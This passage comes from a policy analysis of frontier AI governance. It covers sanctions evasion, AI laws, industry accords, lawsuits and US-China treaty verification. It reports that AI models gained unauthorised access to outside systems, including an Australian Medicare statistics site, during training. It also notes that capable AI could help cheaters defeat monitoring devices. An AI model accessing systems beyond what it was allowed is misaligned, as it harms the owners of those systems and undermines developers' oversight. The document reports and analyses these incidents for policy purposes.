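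Electricity is a lesser obstacle for North Korea. At New Carlisle's power per chip, the data centre would need about 200 megawatts, or around 7% of the country's electricity if it generates about 25 terawatt-hours a year, as South Korean estimates suggest. The country can't reliably supply its people with power, and NK Insider (2026) describes complete darkness across the river from a brightly lit Chinese city. But a government that puts weapons ahead of household lighting could still supply the 200 megawatts. Hiding the data centre would be difficult, as the satellite study of Huawei's Horinger site shows.

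North Korea clearly has capable hackers, but it is harder to judge whether it has the skills to build frontier AI. HRF, a human rights foundation, summarises a South Korean institute's finding that North Korean researchers have made rapid advances in AI despite the chip sanctions. The finding rests partly on published research, which may not reflect what the country can build. Training a frontier model also takes experience of running thousands of chips together, and there is no public evidence that North Korea has trained a large model.

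North Korea is therefore unlikely to build a frontier model in the next few years, but it could well obtain one. It can download open-weight models. Korea JoongAng Daily's *North using generative AI to train hackers, conduct research, experts say* reports that North Korea already uses tools such as ChatGPT. RAND put a leading state's standard operation against an AI developer at roughly $10 million, a tiny fraction of what the Binance thieves took. A stolen model might need only a few dozen chips to run, and North Korea could probably get those through its existing smuggling routes.

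### Countries that might host forbidden development

A wealthy country with plenty of electricity could invite developers whose own governments had told them to stop. The Gulf states are the obvious candidates. Saudi Aramco, the state oil company, has already trained a large model, Metabrain. Epoch AI roughly estimates that the training took 1.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP, about a forty-fifth of Grok 4's total. War is one risk. In April 2026, Epoch AI warned that a long crisis in the Strait of Hormuz could slow data-centre construction and disrupt Gulf investment in AI.

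A company that moved abroad could take its staff and weights, since BIS has deleted its export control on weights. Barnett notes that researchers who moved to an uncooperative country could undermine limits on research. But few people can advance the frontier, so he thinks others would notice if a secret programme recruited many of them. Replacing the computing power would be harder. Most of it is in the United States, and Gulf data centres depend on American chips, which the US government can refuse to license in future. China could supply Huawei chips instead, but Huawei can't yet meet demand at home.

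A permissive country thus needs the United States or China to tolerate it. If only one of them restricted its developers, the other would be a much bigger problem than any small host. If both did, a host would have to rely on chips it already had. Barnett warns that governments expecting a ban might stockpile chips. The world had about 20 million H100e in May 2026, according to Epoch AI, so a country with 1% of them could repeat Grok 4's training run in seven weeks.

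Such a stockpile would lose value as its chips aged, but under a worldwide halt the host would no longer have to keep up with advances elsewhere. It could keep training on the same chips and get more from each run as methods improved. The United States and China could threaten sanctions or force, and Barnett expects each to bring its allies into an agreement. That would be harder if more countries had large numbers of chips and fewer were clearly aligned with either power.

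## How far governments control the AI companies on their own soil

Governments should find it easiest to control frontier AI companies on their own territory, where they can give orders, but they may lack the legal power to compel a developer, the expertise to judge what it is doing, or the will to act. Britain has some of the best government testers in the world, but no law requires companies to submit to their tests. California has a law on frontier AI but few testers. The US federal government has mainly lacked the will to act.

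### What the law can compel

| | Disclosure | Testing | Incident reports | Largest fine | Power to block a release |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| European Union | Required | Required for the largest models | Required, without undue delay | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | Yes |
| California (SB 53) | Required | Developers must describe their tests | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in danger | $1 million per violation | No |
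| New York (RAISE Act, from January 2027) | Required | Developers must describe their tests | Within 72 hours | $1 million, then $3 million | No |
| US federal government | No general duty | Voluntary | No general duty | None specific to AI models | Only through other laws, such as export controls |
| United Kingdom | No general duty | Voluntary | No general duty | None specific to AI models | None specific to AI models |
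| China | Filing with the regulator | Required before a public launch | Within hours for serious cyber incidents | Set by cybersecurity and data laws | Yes |

The EU's AI Act has applied to general-purpose models since August 2025. A developer that puts one on the European market must document it, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. If training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP, the law presumes that the model poses a "systemic risk", and the developer must also test it, reduce the risks, secure the weights and report serious incidents. Under the Act's timetable, the European Commission could enforce these duties from 2 August 2026. The Commission can demand documents, test a model itself and, as a last resort, order the developer to withdraw it. Models on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

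Grok 4 used about fifty times the compute at which the presumption applies. Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking was only about seven months behind OpenAI's models, but Epoch AI estimates that it used less than half that threshold. The Commission can designate a smaller model as a systemic risk, but someone has to identify it first. The Act also depends on a model reaching the European market, so it may not cover a model that a company in California uses only for its own research.

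California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies to developers that train models with more than 10²⁶ operations. Its main duties fall on those with over $500 million in yearly revenue, which must publish and follow a safety framework, report on each new model before release, and send the state summaries of the risks from models they use internally. The law also protects employees who report dangers. Its fine of up to $1 million per violation is a weak deterrent, since Anthropic was spending about that much on computing every 13 minutes in the third quarter of 2026.

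New York's legislature originally passed a stronger bill, which would have barred the release of a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, with fines of up to $30 million for repeat violations. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill, the RAISE Act, in December 2025 on condition that legislators rewrite it to resemble California's law. The rewrite removed the ban and cut the fines. Illinois also passed a transparency law in early 2026, according to Amodei.

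Congress has passed nothing comparable. An executive order by President Trump slightly enlarged the federal role in 2026, but Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) reports that Amodei wanted it to make testing mandatory. Federal officials can still act abruptly under laws written for other purposes, as they did in June when they took Anthropic's best models off the market for twenty days. That power is large, but it comes with no published standard that a developer could meet in advance.

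In Britain, the AI Security Institute tests frontier models with their developers' consent. In its 2024 election manifesto, Labour promised binding rules for the most powerful models, but it had not introduced a bill by early 2026.

China requires companies to pass a security assessment and file with the internet regulator before they offer a chatbot to the public. The regulator can reject a filing or suspend a service later. The national standard lists 31 risks to test for, and most concern forbidden content, discrimination or violations of people's rights. Loss of control over an AI system is not among them. The rules exempt models that a company develops but does not offer to the Chinese public. Beijing therefore has more power over releases than Washington, but uses it mainly to address risks other than loss of control.

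### The White House Accord

After several companies' models broke into outside systems over the summer, the Trump administration chose a voluntary agreement. According to *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026), the heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed it with Trump on 29 September, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, signed for his company.

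The text asks for four layers of control. According to Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026), a company must first monitor its models during training and use for dangers such as cyberattacks and biological or chemical threats, and ensure that they "do not hack or access technical systems in unintended ways". An internal team then checks that the monitoring works, and an outside auditor assesses it. Finally, an independent committee of the company's board receives all their reports and makes sure problems get fixed.

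Trump called the accord "morally binding", but it names no penalty for a company that breaks it. According to TechSpot's *Trump unveils voluntary AI safety pact, backs more data centers* (2026), companies can apparently choose their own evaluators and keep the findings private. Outsiders might therefore never learn of a breach. If a company lied to customers about its audits, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) could perhaps sue it for deception under existing law, but Trump's own appointees would decide whether to do so.

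The signatories disagreed about what they had signed. Basu reports that Amodei called it only "a start", while David Sacks said the companies were now "accepting responsibility" for safety.

### Amodei's proposal and the question of who sets the pace

Amodei published his proposals for a federal law two months later. Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, sets out the five principles:

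1. Developers assess the risks whenever they begin training a frontier model or start using one internally, and disclose serious incidents.
2. A government agency or licensed third party tests every frontier model, and the government can block a release, a training run or internal use.
3. Outside evaluators work inside each company with roughly the access an employee has.
4. A "speed limit" prevents AI from improving itself without human involvement.
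5. The law moderates how fast capabilities advance across the industry.

This goes well beyond his June proposal, in which the government could block a model's deployment but not its training. The fifth principle would work through capability thresholds, according to Parekh. A company could not train or deploy a more capable model until its safety and security had improved to match. The law would apply only to companies at or near the frontier, and states could still pass stricter laws.

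The speed limit would be a waiting period before a company could use a significantly better model to build the next one. Amodei suggests 60 to 90 days. Research would continue at the old speed during the wait, so if the new model would make research *s* times as fast, a wait of *T* days would delay the next model by *T*(1 − 1/*s*) days. With a 90-day wait, the delay is 15 days if the model would speed up research by 20%, and 45 days if it would double the speed. The rule would therefore slow companies most when self-improvement was fastest. A company that trained two such models a year, each doubling its research speed, would lose about three months a year, a large part of the six-to-nine-month lead over China that Sacks reports.

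Anthropic has voluntarily adopted a weaker version, with a 14-day wait. It has also postponed training its next model from November to January at the earliest and moved more than 100 technical staff to safety and security work. Amodei calls these steps experiments rather than permanent commitments. The company's shares rose about 8% in early trading on the day of the announcement, so investors did not seem to expect the steps to hurt it much.

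Karpf objects to companies designing their own supervision. In response to the September essay, he asked who would pay the embedded evaluators. He argues that they would depend on the people they are checking if Anthropic's backers paid them, and that the best evaluators would soon apply for jobs at Anthropic if nobody matched its salaries. He compares the arrangement to Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that audited Enron until the energy company collapsed in a fraud scandal. He would rather have regulators such as the FTC enforce the law aggressively, and he thinks Amodei supports only rules that favour Anthropic.

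Amodei concedes part of this in his November essay, writing that "no one should trust self-regulation by large tech companies as a complete solution", since a single company's defection could endanger the public. Mandatory, government-licensed evaluators would be harder to dismiss or ignore than ones Anthropic invites in. But licensing does not settle who pays them, and a rule that copies Anthropic's existing practices would still cost its competitors more than Anthropic. Legislators could reduce both problems by funding the evaluators from a levy on all frontier developers and writing the standards themselves.

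### What the courts can do

Companies that want to slow AI development together face a legal obstacle. On 18 September 2026, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, Musk's AI business (Associated Press, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown*). The plaintiffs allege that the companies' leaders formed an illegal agreement among competitors when they publicly supported slower development.

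American antitrust law lets a company delay its own model for any reason, but competitors may not agree to limit what they produce. Safety is a poor defence for such an agreement. In 1978 the Supreme Court struck down an engineering society's ban on competitive bidding, although the society argued that price competition would lead to dangerous buildings. Subscribers who sue still have to show that the companies made an agreement, and similar public statements are weak evidence of one. Companies may jointly ask the government for a law, even one that would restrict competition.

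Amodei had asked for a narrow antitrust waiver to hold safety talks, while OpenAI's Sam Altman said safety work did not have to wait for one. In the US Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026), most of the experts who answered opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators. A law that set the pace of development for all companies would largely avoid the antitrust problem, because they would be complying with the law rather than with an agreement among themselves.

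A second lawsuit seeks a court-ordered halt to frontier AI development, which legislators have not imposed. On 12 November, Public Citizen and other nonprofits sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division in San Francisco, according to Claims Journal's *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (2026). The nonprofits rely on California's law against unfair business practices and quote the companies' leaders on the danger to humanity.

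That law allows a judge to order a company to stop an unfair practice, but a private plaintiff must have lost money or property because of the practice. California's Supreme Court ruled in 2023 that an organisation can meet this test if it diverted staff time to respond to the practice. That ruling may help the nonprofits, but they would still have to persuade a judge to stop an entire line of research over a harm that has not happened yet. Judges usually leave such decisions to legislatures. The suit could still matter if it forces the companies to hand over internal documents about risk.

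### The Medicare breach

In June 2026, OpenAI's models gained unauthorised access to Australian government websites during internal training and evaluation, which tested how much a government would learn about a developer's mistakes and how well it could respond. OpenAI's *How we will do better for Australia* (2026) identifies one of the websites as a service that reports statistics on Medicare, the public health insurance scheme. *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (Gibson, 2026) reports that the company discovered the breaches in August and told the authorities in September through a general email address. Its chief strategy officer later apologised to a parliamentary committee (White, *OpenAI outlines updated safety measures in response to Australia Medicare portal breach*).

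OpenAI did not notice the breach for about two months, so nobody outside the company could have reported it during that time. A reporting deadline would have shortened only the second delay, between August and September. California's law probably would not have helped, because its definition of a critical safety incident mostly requires death, injury or a catastrophic risk, and the reports go to the state's emergency office rather than to the victim.

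The Australian government was also slow to respond, as shown by emails and texts described in Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). The prime minister's department's *Rapid Review into Australian Government arrangements for an AI‑driven cyber incident* found OpenAI's disclosure inadequate. It also found that the government's procedures worked well for malicious hackers but were not designed for an incident like this. Officials were unsure whether it was anything new, so they did not consider the wider implications early on. This was a failure of expertise that a reporting law alone would not have prevented.

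On 10 November the Australian government said it would create an AI safety regulator. According to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), the regulator could impose "significant penalties" on companies that breach safety duties, refuse independent checks of their models or fail to report cyber incidents quickly. The government also accepted all 18 of the review's recommendations. One proposal is to make it a crime for a company to fail to take reasonable steps to prevent harm that its model then causes. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese would not say whether OpenAI had escaped charges because it had broken no law.

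None of these measures is binding yet. The Express Tribune's *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach* (2026) says reporting will become mandatory, but EconoTimes' *Australia Accepts 18 AI Review Recommendations on Cyber Risks* (2026) notes that under the recommendations officials need only consider it, with no start date set. The Straits Times' *Australia steps up response to AI after OpenAI bot breaches health system* (2026) says new laws are expected from 2027. The Australian Computer Society, which represents technology workers, asked where the government would find people able to test the models.

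The United States has a similar problem. In 2026, OpenAI published a policy blueprint that would strengthen CAISI, the federal testing centre. *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), the Institute for Security and Technology's critique of that blueprint, argues that the duties it lists must be carried out in order, because requirements such as severe-risk evaluations depend on other steps that OpenAI left unstated. If a legislature mandates tests before anyone has agreed how to run them, it may get little more than paperwork.

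Australia has a further difficulty because OpenAI does its main work abroad. Australia can fine the company's local business or restrict its sales, but it can't easily inspect a training run in the United States. The PM&C review therefore recommends encouraging frontier companies to do research and training in Australia, so that the government has more leverage over them. However, the government may find it harder to punish companies it is trying to attract.

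### Competition with China as an argument against rules

Politicians and companies have often argued that a safety rule would help China or other foreign rivals. The argument's record is mixed:

| Rule or proposal | The competition argument | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| EU duties for general-purpose models, 2023 | France, Germany and Italy wanted self-regulation to help European firms against foreign rivals | The EU adopted binding duties |
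| California's SB 1047, a stricter forerunner of SB 53, 2024 | OpenAI cited American competitiveness and national security | The governor vetoed it, mainly for other reasons |
| Biden's reporting duty for large training runs, January 2025 | Trump made American AI "dominance" the aim of policy | Trump revoked it |
| A ten-year ban on enforcing state AI laws, 2025 | Senator Ted Cruz and others said that state rules would help China | The Senate removed the ban 99–1 |
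| California's SB 53, 2025 | OpenAI warned that state rules could have lost America the space race | The governor signed it |
| Coordinated slowdown, September 2026 | Trump said that "whoever wins AI wins" | A voluntary accord |

The argument has worked best on presidents, who can act alone, and worst in legislatures. It is seldom the only reason for an outcome, since companies also object to rules that cost them money. Governments can lack the will to regulate even when they aren't worried about a rival. In December 2025 Australia paused its plans for mandatory guardrails to speed up the use of AI, for a possible gain of $116 billion, according to 9News' *Australia to 'Accelerate' Broad Adoption of AI Under New National Plan* (2025). By July 2026, SBS reported, the government had begun to reverse course, before it knew about the Medicare breach.

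The Trump administration has put the argument at the centre of its policy. It called its main AI strategy *Winning the Race* (2025), and in December 2025 Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. An executive order can't cancel those laws itself, because only Congress or a court can do that. In a national policy framework, the White House (2026) asked Congress to override state laws that burden AI development. That was still only a proposal in July, and Stanton wrote at the end of November that federal AI legislation had largely stalled.

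Two facts weaken the claim that safety rules would make the United States lose the AI race to China. China already requires tests before a public launch, and its developers have stayed about seven months behind the frontier under that system. Since SB 53 took effect, American companies have released their most capable models to date. But both sets of rules are fairly easy to follow, so neither shows how much a 90-day wait or a power to block training would burden developers. Amodei responds to the China objection by proposing to combine domestic rules with export controls, stronger security for model weights and measures against distillation. His plan would require Washington to carry out two difficult policies at once.

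Democrats will control both houses of Congress from January 2027, and their leaders have promised AI legislation. Shobita Parthasarathy of the University of Michigan told Stanton that Republicans had "seen the consequences of their inaction" and might cooperate. Steven Cohen of Columbia University expects Trump to veto whatever passes. Overriding a veto would take a two-thirds vote in each house.

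## Whether an agreement between rivals could be checked

If the United States and China agreed to limit AI development, each would have to show the other how many AI chips it has, where they are and what they are computing. Counting and locating the chips mostly requires access and record-keeping. Finding out what they are computing is much harder, because that information is a trade secret and often a military secret.

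A milder limit on AI development can require each side to reveal more than a strict one would. A total shutdown would be the easiest to check, since idle chips use little electricity and give off little heat. The draft treaty from Scher and colleagues would let people keep using existing models, so inspectors would have to tell a data centre that is answering queries from one that is training a new model. Dario Amodei's proposed speed limit would be harder still to check, because inspectors couldn't tell by counting chips which model a company's engineers are using to build the next one.

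### What each method can establish

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* concludes that many of the ideal technical solutions do not exist yet, but that physical access to data centres can often replace them. Mauricio Baker, Gabriel Kulp and colleagues reached a similar view in *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), which describes six largely independent approaches. One relies on security features inside the chips, two on separate monitoring devices attached to them, and three on people, such as informants. Baker and colleagues warn that developers have yet to build or stress-test many of these technologies.

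| Method | What it can establish | What it misses | State of readiness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip register | Who holds each chip made since the register began | Older, smuggled or secretly made chips | Makers have serial numbers and sales records; no international register exists |
| Satellite and power data | That a large site exists, and its rough size | Small sites; what the chips are doing | In use |
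| Inspections | That declared chips are where their owner says | Sites nobody has declared | Needs permission more than technology |
| Location checks | That a chip is within a certain distance of a server | What it is computing; chips that don't respond | Early software |
| Records of computing work | That a declared training run was what the developer said | Work on undeclared chips | Research prototypes |
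| Informants | Secret sites, intentions and new methods | Anything no insider reports | Protection exists in some national laws |

Inspectors would register each AI chip as it left the factory, and owners would report every later sale or move. Rivals have accepted inspectors at their factories before. From 1988, American inspectors watched the gates of a Soviet missile factory at Votkinsk, and Soviet inspectors did the same at a plant in Utah.

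Inspectors could check a random sample of the declared chips instead of every one. If a fraction *f* of the declared chips is missing, a random sample of *n* will include at least one missing chip with probability 1 − (1 − *f*)ⁿ. For example, if a country declares a million chips and has secretly moved 10,000 of them, or 1%, a sample of 300 would expose this about 95% of the time. But this method would not detect chips that the country never declared.

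Location checks use the speed of light. A signal in optical fibre covers about 200 kilometres in a thousandth of a second. If a server in Singapore gets a chip's reply within five thousandths of a second of sending a request, the chip can be at most 500 kilometres away, because the signal has to travel both ways. It could be in Kuala Lumpur but not in Shenzhen, which is about 2,600 kilometres away. The chip's owner can delay a reply but can't make it arrive sooner, so a chip can't appear closer than it is.

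Reuters reported in December 2025 that Nvidia had built software of this kind, which customers could choose to install. The check works only if the reply comes from the chip itself, which proves its identity with a secret key. An owner who extracts the key can have another machine reply in the chip's place. In an October 2025 attack called TEE.fail, academic researchers used equipment costing under $1,000 to extract such keys from Intel and AMD server processors. They showed that this also undermined the protections on Nvidia's AI chips. The attack required physical access to the machine, which a government cheating on a treaty would have.

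### Checking the work without seeing the secrets

Yonadav Shavit proposed a way to check training runs in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023). During training, each chip occasionally saves a fingerprint of the model's weights, a short code that changes if any of the weights change. The developer keeps the full weights, data and code. Inspectors later choose a few segments of the run at random, repeat them on chips they trust, and see whether they get the same weights. They also collect fingerprints from a sample of chips and check that each one belongs to a declared run.

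Checking a training run by repeating parts of it would be fairly cheap. Suppose a developer divides a training run the size of Grok 4's into 10,000 segments and fakes 10% of them to hide other work. Inspectors who repeat 30 segments have a 96% chance of picking at least one fake. That takes 0.3% of the original computing, or about $1.5 million.

Chips don't always round numbers the same way, so repeating a segment of a training run can give slightly different results even if the developer was honest. Inspectors have to allow some error, and a dishonest developer might hide work within that allowance. Inspectors repeating a segment would also handle the developer's data and weights. They could use a sealed machine in the developer's own building that reports only a pass or a fail, but both countries would have to trust the machine. Cryptographers can in principle prove that a computation was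 done correctly without revealing anything else, but the proofs take far too much computing for a frontier training run.

The records also have to account for all of a chip's time. A developer could claim that chips doing forbidden training were idle or answering users' queries. Monitoring devices on the power supply and network cables could help, since training and answering queries usually produce different patterns of traffic. But a developer who knew what the devices measured could try to imitate the permitted pattern.

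A treaty could limit the connections between groups of chips instead of monitoring the work they do, an option that *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* discusses. If each group could exchange only one gigabit a second with the outside, it could still send text to hundreds of thousands of users at once. But ordinary training of a model like DeepSeek's V3, which has 671 billion weights, would be impractical across several groups. Each exchange of changes to the weights would take about three hours, so the 235,000 exchanges needed would take 80 years.

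Better methods for training over slow connections weaken this limit. With DiLoCo, which lets each group work alone for up to 500 steps, the same run would need about 470 exchanges and spend roughly two months on them. Inspectors could make the connection a hundred times slower, which would raise the exchange time to 16 years, but this would also impair legitimate services that send images or video.

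### People as a check

A secret project on the scale of a frontier developer would involve hundreds of people. If 500 people knew about it and each had a 0.5% chance of reporting it in a given year, there would be a 92% chance that at least one of them reported it that year. If fear cut each person's chance to 0.05%, the overall chance would fall to 22%. Real employees don't decide independently, but the calculation shows why protecting informants matters so much.

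Present laws protect whistleblowers only when they report within their own country. California's SB 53 covers an employee who tells the authorities about a danger, but an engineer in either country who reported a secret government project to the rival state's inspectors could go to prison for espionage. Mordechai Vanunu, a technician who revealed details of Israel's nuclear weapons programme to a British newspaper in 1986, spent 18 years in prison. A treaty would have to make it legal to report to its inspectors, and probably offer informants and their families somewhere else to live.

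Amodei's embedded evaluators would also work inside the AI companies. He calls them the key step in making any commitment on pace verifiable, and suggests METR, an American non-profit that studies dangerous AI behaviour. According to his November essay, they have started work at Anthropic. They could notice a new training method or a model in internal use, which chip monitoring would miss. But Beijing has little reason to trust an American evaluator's word about an American company, and Washington would be just as wary of a Chinese evaluator at DeepSeek. Each would want its own people inside the other's companies, and Chatham House thinks China can't accept that.

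### How long the missing methods would take

A register and inspections could begin soonest. The draft treaty's 120-day deadline for declaring clusters is ambitious, but meeting it requires no new technology. Monitoring devices still have to be developed and then tested over a long period by skilled attackers trying to defeat them.

Features built into chips would take longer. A leading chip takes a year or more to design, and the owners of existing chips would keep using them. If the world's computing power kept growing 3.3-fold a year, chips with the new features would provide about 91% of it two years after all factories began making them. That suggests the whole process would take at least three to four years from the decision to start. The other 9% would still be a large amount of computing power, because it would include most of today's chips, and 1% of those could repeat Grok 4's training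 run.

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* lists verification methods that need early research if they are to be ready when governments want them. It also warns that verification may be very difficult to protect against highly capable AI, which could help a cheating government find flaws in a monitoring device. A method that passes tests in 2027 might therefore fail against the models of 2030.

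### How soon someone would notice a secret data centre

Suppose a government secretly builds a data centre with the computing power of 200,000 H100 chips. It would draw about 310 megawatts if it were as power-efficient as the New Carlisle data centre. If construction took 18 months, satellites could photograph the earthworks, then the substation and power lines, and finally the rows of cooling units. Commercial satellites photograph nearly all of the world's land every day, but not in fine detail, so the difficulty is knowing where to look more closely.

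No published record shows how often such searches succeed, but a range of assumptions gives some idea:

| Chance of discovery each month | Chance of discovery within 18 months | Time until discovery is more likely than not |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 30% | about 3 years |
| 5% | 60% | 14 months |
| 10% | 85% | 7 months |

The bottom row seems the most realistic for a new site in open country, since Cottier and Bye were able to study Huawei's Horinger site without government intelligence. A major power would also have intercepted messages, informants and records of large equipment orders, and would probably notice such a site within a year, before it opened.

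A government could save time and avoid attention by putting a secret data centre in an existing building. Elon Musk's xAI turned a disused appliance factory in Memphis into a data centre with 100,000 chips in 122 days. If a secret project had a 10% chance of being discovered each month, the chance of discovering it within four months would be only 34%. But its power supply could still reveal it. In April 2025 an environmental group photographed the Memphis site from the air with a thermal camera and found 33 gas turbines giving off heat, far more than local officials had said were running.

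National electricity statistics would not reveal this data centre. China uses about 10,000 terawatt-hours a year, and the data centre would use 2.7, or less than 0.03%. A medium-sized aluminium smelter uses about as much, so a disused smelter would be a good place to hide it. Governments have also hidden other large buildings. Syria began building a nuclear reactor in about 2001, disguised its shape and left out the usual cooling tower, and Israeli and American intelligence did not identify it with confidence until 2007.

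The timing of the discovery matters because a finished site could break a treaty very quickly. At the speed of Grok 4's training run, 200,000 H100-equivalents would pass the draft treaty's limit of 10²⁴ FLOP in under two and a half hours. A frontier-sized run would take seven weeks, which leaves a little time to respond. Cheating at a declared site is harder to detect by satellite. Cottier and Bye's highest estimate for Horinger is about four times their lowest, so its owner could add tens of thousands of chips without contradicting the satellite evidence.

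A small cluster leaves almost nothing for outsiders to detect. Sixteen H100s draw about 25 kilowatts, roughly as much as 20 American homes, and fit in two or three server cabinets. Linking many hidden clusters over the internet would create more traffic and involve more people, but it would not require a construction site.

A change in algorithms leaves no physical sign. If researchers find a way to train the same model with a tenth of the compute, they can use declared, inspected chips, stay under the limit and still build what the treaty was meant to prevent. Inspectors who tested the finished models might notice the improvement, as might an informant or an on-site evaluator. The two governments could instead lower the compute limit regularly, but they would have to agree each time, and more clusters would come under inspection.

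### The comparison with nuclear inspections

Nuclear inspectors also track a scarce material that only a few expensive plants can make. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) counts enriched uranium and plutonium, puts seals and cameras on stores, and compares what it finds with each country's declarations. A chip register would work in much the same way, and it too could miss whatever a country didn't declare. Before 1991 inspectors regularly checked Iraq's declared material while Iraq ran a secret weapons programme, partly at a site they were inspecting. In 1997 the IAEA responded with the Additional Protocol, which gives inspectors access to more places in the countries that accept it.

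Unlike computing, nuclear work leaves physical traces that inspectors can find later. In 2003, IAEA inspectors wiped surfaces in an Iranian workshop and found particles of enriched uranium, although Iran had renovated the building before letting them take samples. A chip that trained a forbidden model last month is physically the same as one that answered users' questions. Once the owner has moved the weights and deleted the logs, inspectors would have no evidence to find, so they would need monitoring in place while the chips were running.

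The nuclear system therefore gives some reason to think that chips could be counted, but much less reason to think that their use could be checked. It also took decades to build. The IAEA opened in 1957 and didn't have the Additional Protocol until 1997.

### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

The two governments have begun to discuss AI risks, but they have not publicly discussed limits. Their first official talks took place in Geneva in May 2024. Later that year Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* describes the nuclear statement as the only concrete understanding on AI the two countries had reached before the 2026 talks. It also notes that the Geneva talks did not continue after the change of administration in Washington.

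Trump and Xi agreed to restart government talks when Trump visited China in May 2026, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). They met again in Washington in September. The official Chinese release, in Xinhua's *China, U.S. reach consensus on eight outcomes in Xi's visit* (2026), lists a communication channel for AI incidents and a dialogue on AI's risks and benefits, with a round in November. The White House text, quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), is nearly identical but uses Trump's preferred term "super intelligence".

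Neither text defines an incident or requires anyone to report one. *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that on 10 November Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent added that the two sides expected to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reports that a week later public statements still did not explain who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert.

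The leaders met in Shenzhen on 19 November, their third meeting that year. Xi said the two countries should coordinate to guard against AI safety risks and keep AI under human control, according to Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026). The two leaders agreed to draw up an action plan for the relationship as a whole. In the longer Chinese account, *习近平会见美国总统特朗普* (杨 and 王, 2026), Trump lists super intelligence, farm products and energy as areas for more cooperation. Neither account mentions the incident channel or whether the November round of talks took place. Disputes over AI chips and export controls remained open, according to *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026).

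Nothing made public from either summit covers the size of training runs, the number of chips, or inspections. A government can also use the hotline to share only what it knows. OpenAI took about two months to notice the Medicare breach. If its models had broken into a Chinese system instead, the US government could not have warned China until OpenAI told it about the breach.

The hotline could still prevent a disaster in which a government mistakes an accident for an attack. Godek and Elmgren, in *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, recommend regular meetings with a narrow agenda, modeled on the two militaries' talks about encounters at sea. But political disputes can interrupt such talks. China cancelled the military talks in August 2022 after the Speaker of the US House visited Taiwan, and they resumed only in 2024. In Brookings' *The Beijing Brief* (2026), Edelman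 says that the AI dialogue rests on mutual interest without mutual trust, and that the wider political relationship is one of the main obstacles.

Xiao Qian, writing for Tsinghua University's security research centre, CISS, would begin cooperation with preventing misuse by non-state groups, especially in hacking and biology. Both governments want to prevent such misuse, and they could work on it without letting each other into their data centres. Because this work wouldn't require inspections, its success would be little evidence of whether they would accept them.

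### Chip controls and trust

Export controls can make a later agreement harder to check, because smuggled chips have false papers and their owners have good reason to keep them out of any register. The low and high ends of Epoch AI's estimate of the computing power smuggled into China by the end of 2025 differ by 1.3 million H100 equivalents. That difference would be enough for six clusters of the size in the secret data centre example.

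Beijing may not know the number either, since private dealers handle many of the chips. It could order owners to declare them, but the declarations would give US prosecutors evidence against the sellers. A workable treaty would probably need an amnesty for chips already in China, which would be unpopular in a Congress that wants tougher penalties for smuggling.

Chips that China buys or rents legally are easier to count than those it smuggles in or makes itself. The H200 licences require checks on the customer, and an American cloud company knows how much computing power it rents to ByteDance. If Washington closes these routes, Chinese companies will rely more on Huawei, whose output foreigners can only estimate. But strict enforcement would also reduce smuggling and leave China with fewer chips to hide.

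It is uncertain how export controls affect China's willingness to agree. Beijing described the November rule on remote access as economic coercion, yet Xi asked for closer coordination on AI safety on the day it took effect. The controls have not stopped the talks, but so far China has not been asked to give anything up in them. Agreeing to a count of its chips would be a large concession, and Chinese officials might reasonably fear that Washington would use the resulting list to find targets for its next round of controls.

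The United States could offer to license more chips if China registered them and let inspectors see them. This would give the United States a better count of China's chips, but it would also narrow the American lead that the controls are meant to protect. Chinese regulators have already questioned Nvidia over alleged security risks in the H20, so they are unlikely to accept chips that report their location to an American company. They would be more likely to accept separate monitoring devices that engineers from both countries could design and take apart.
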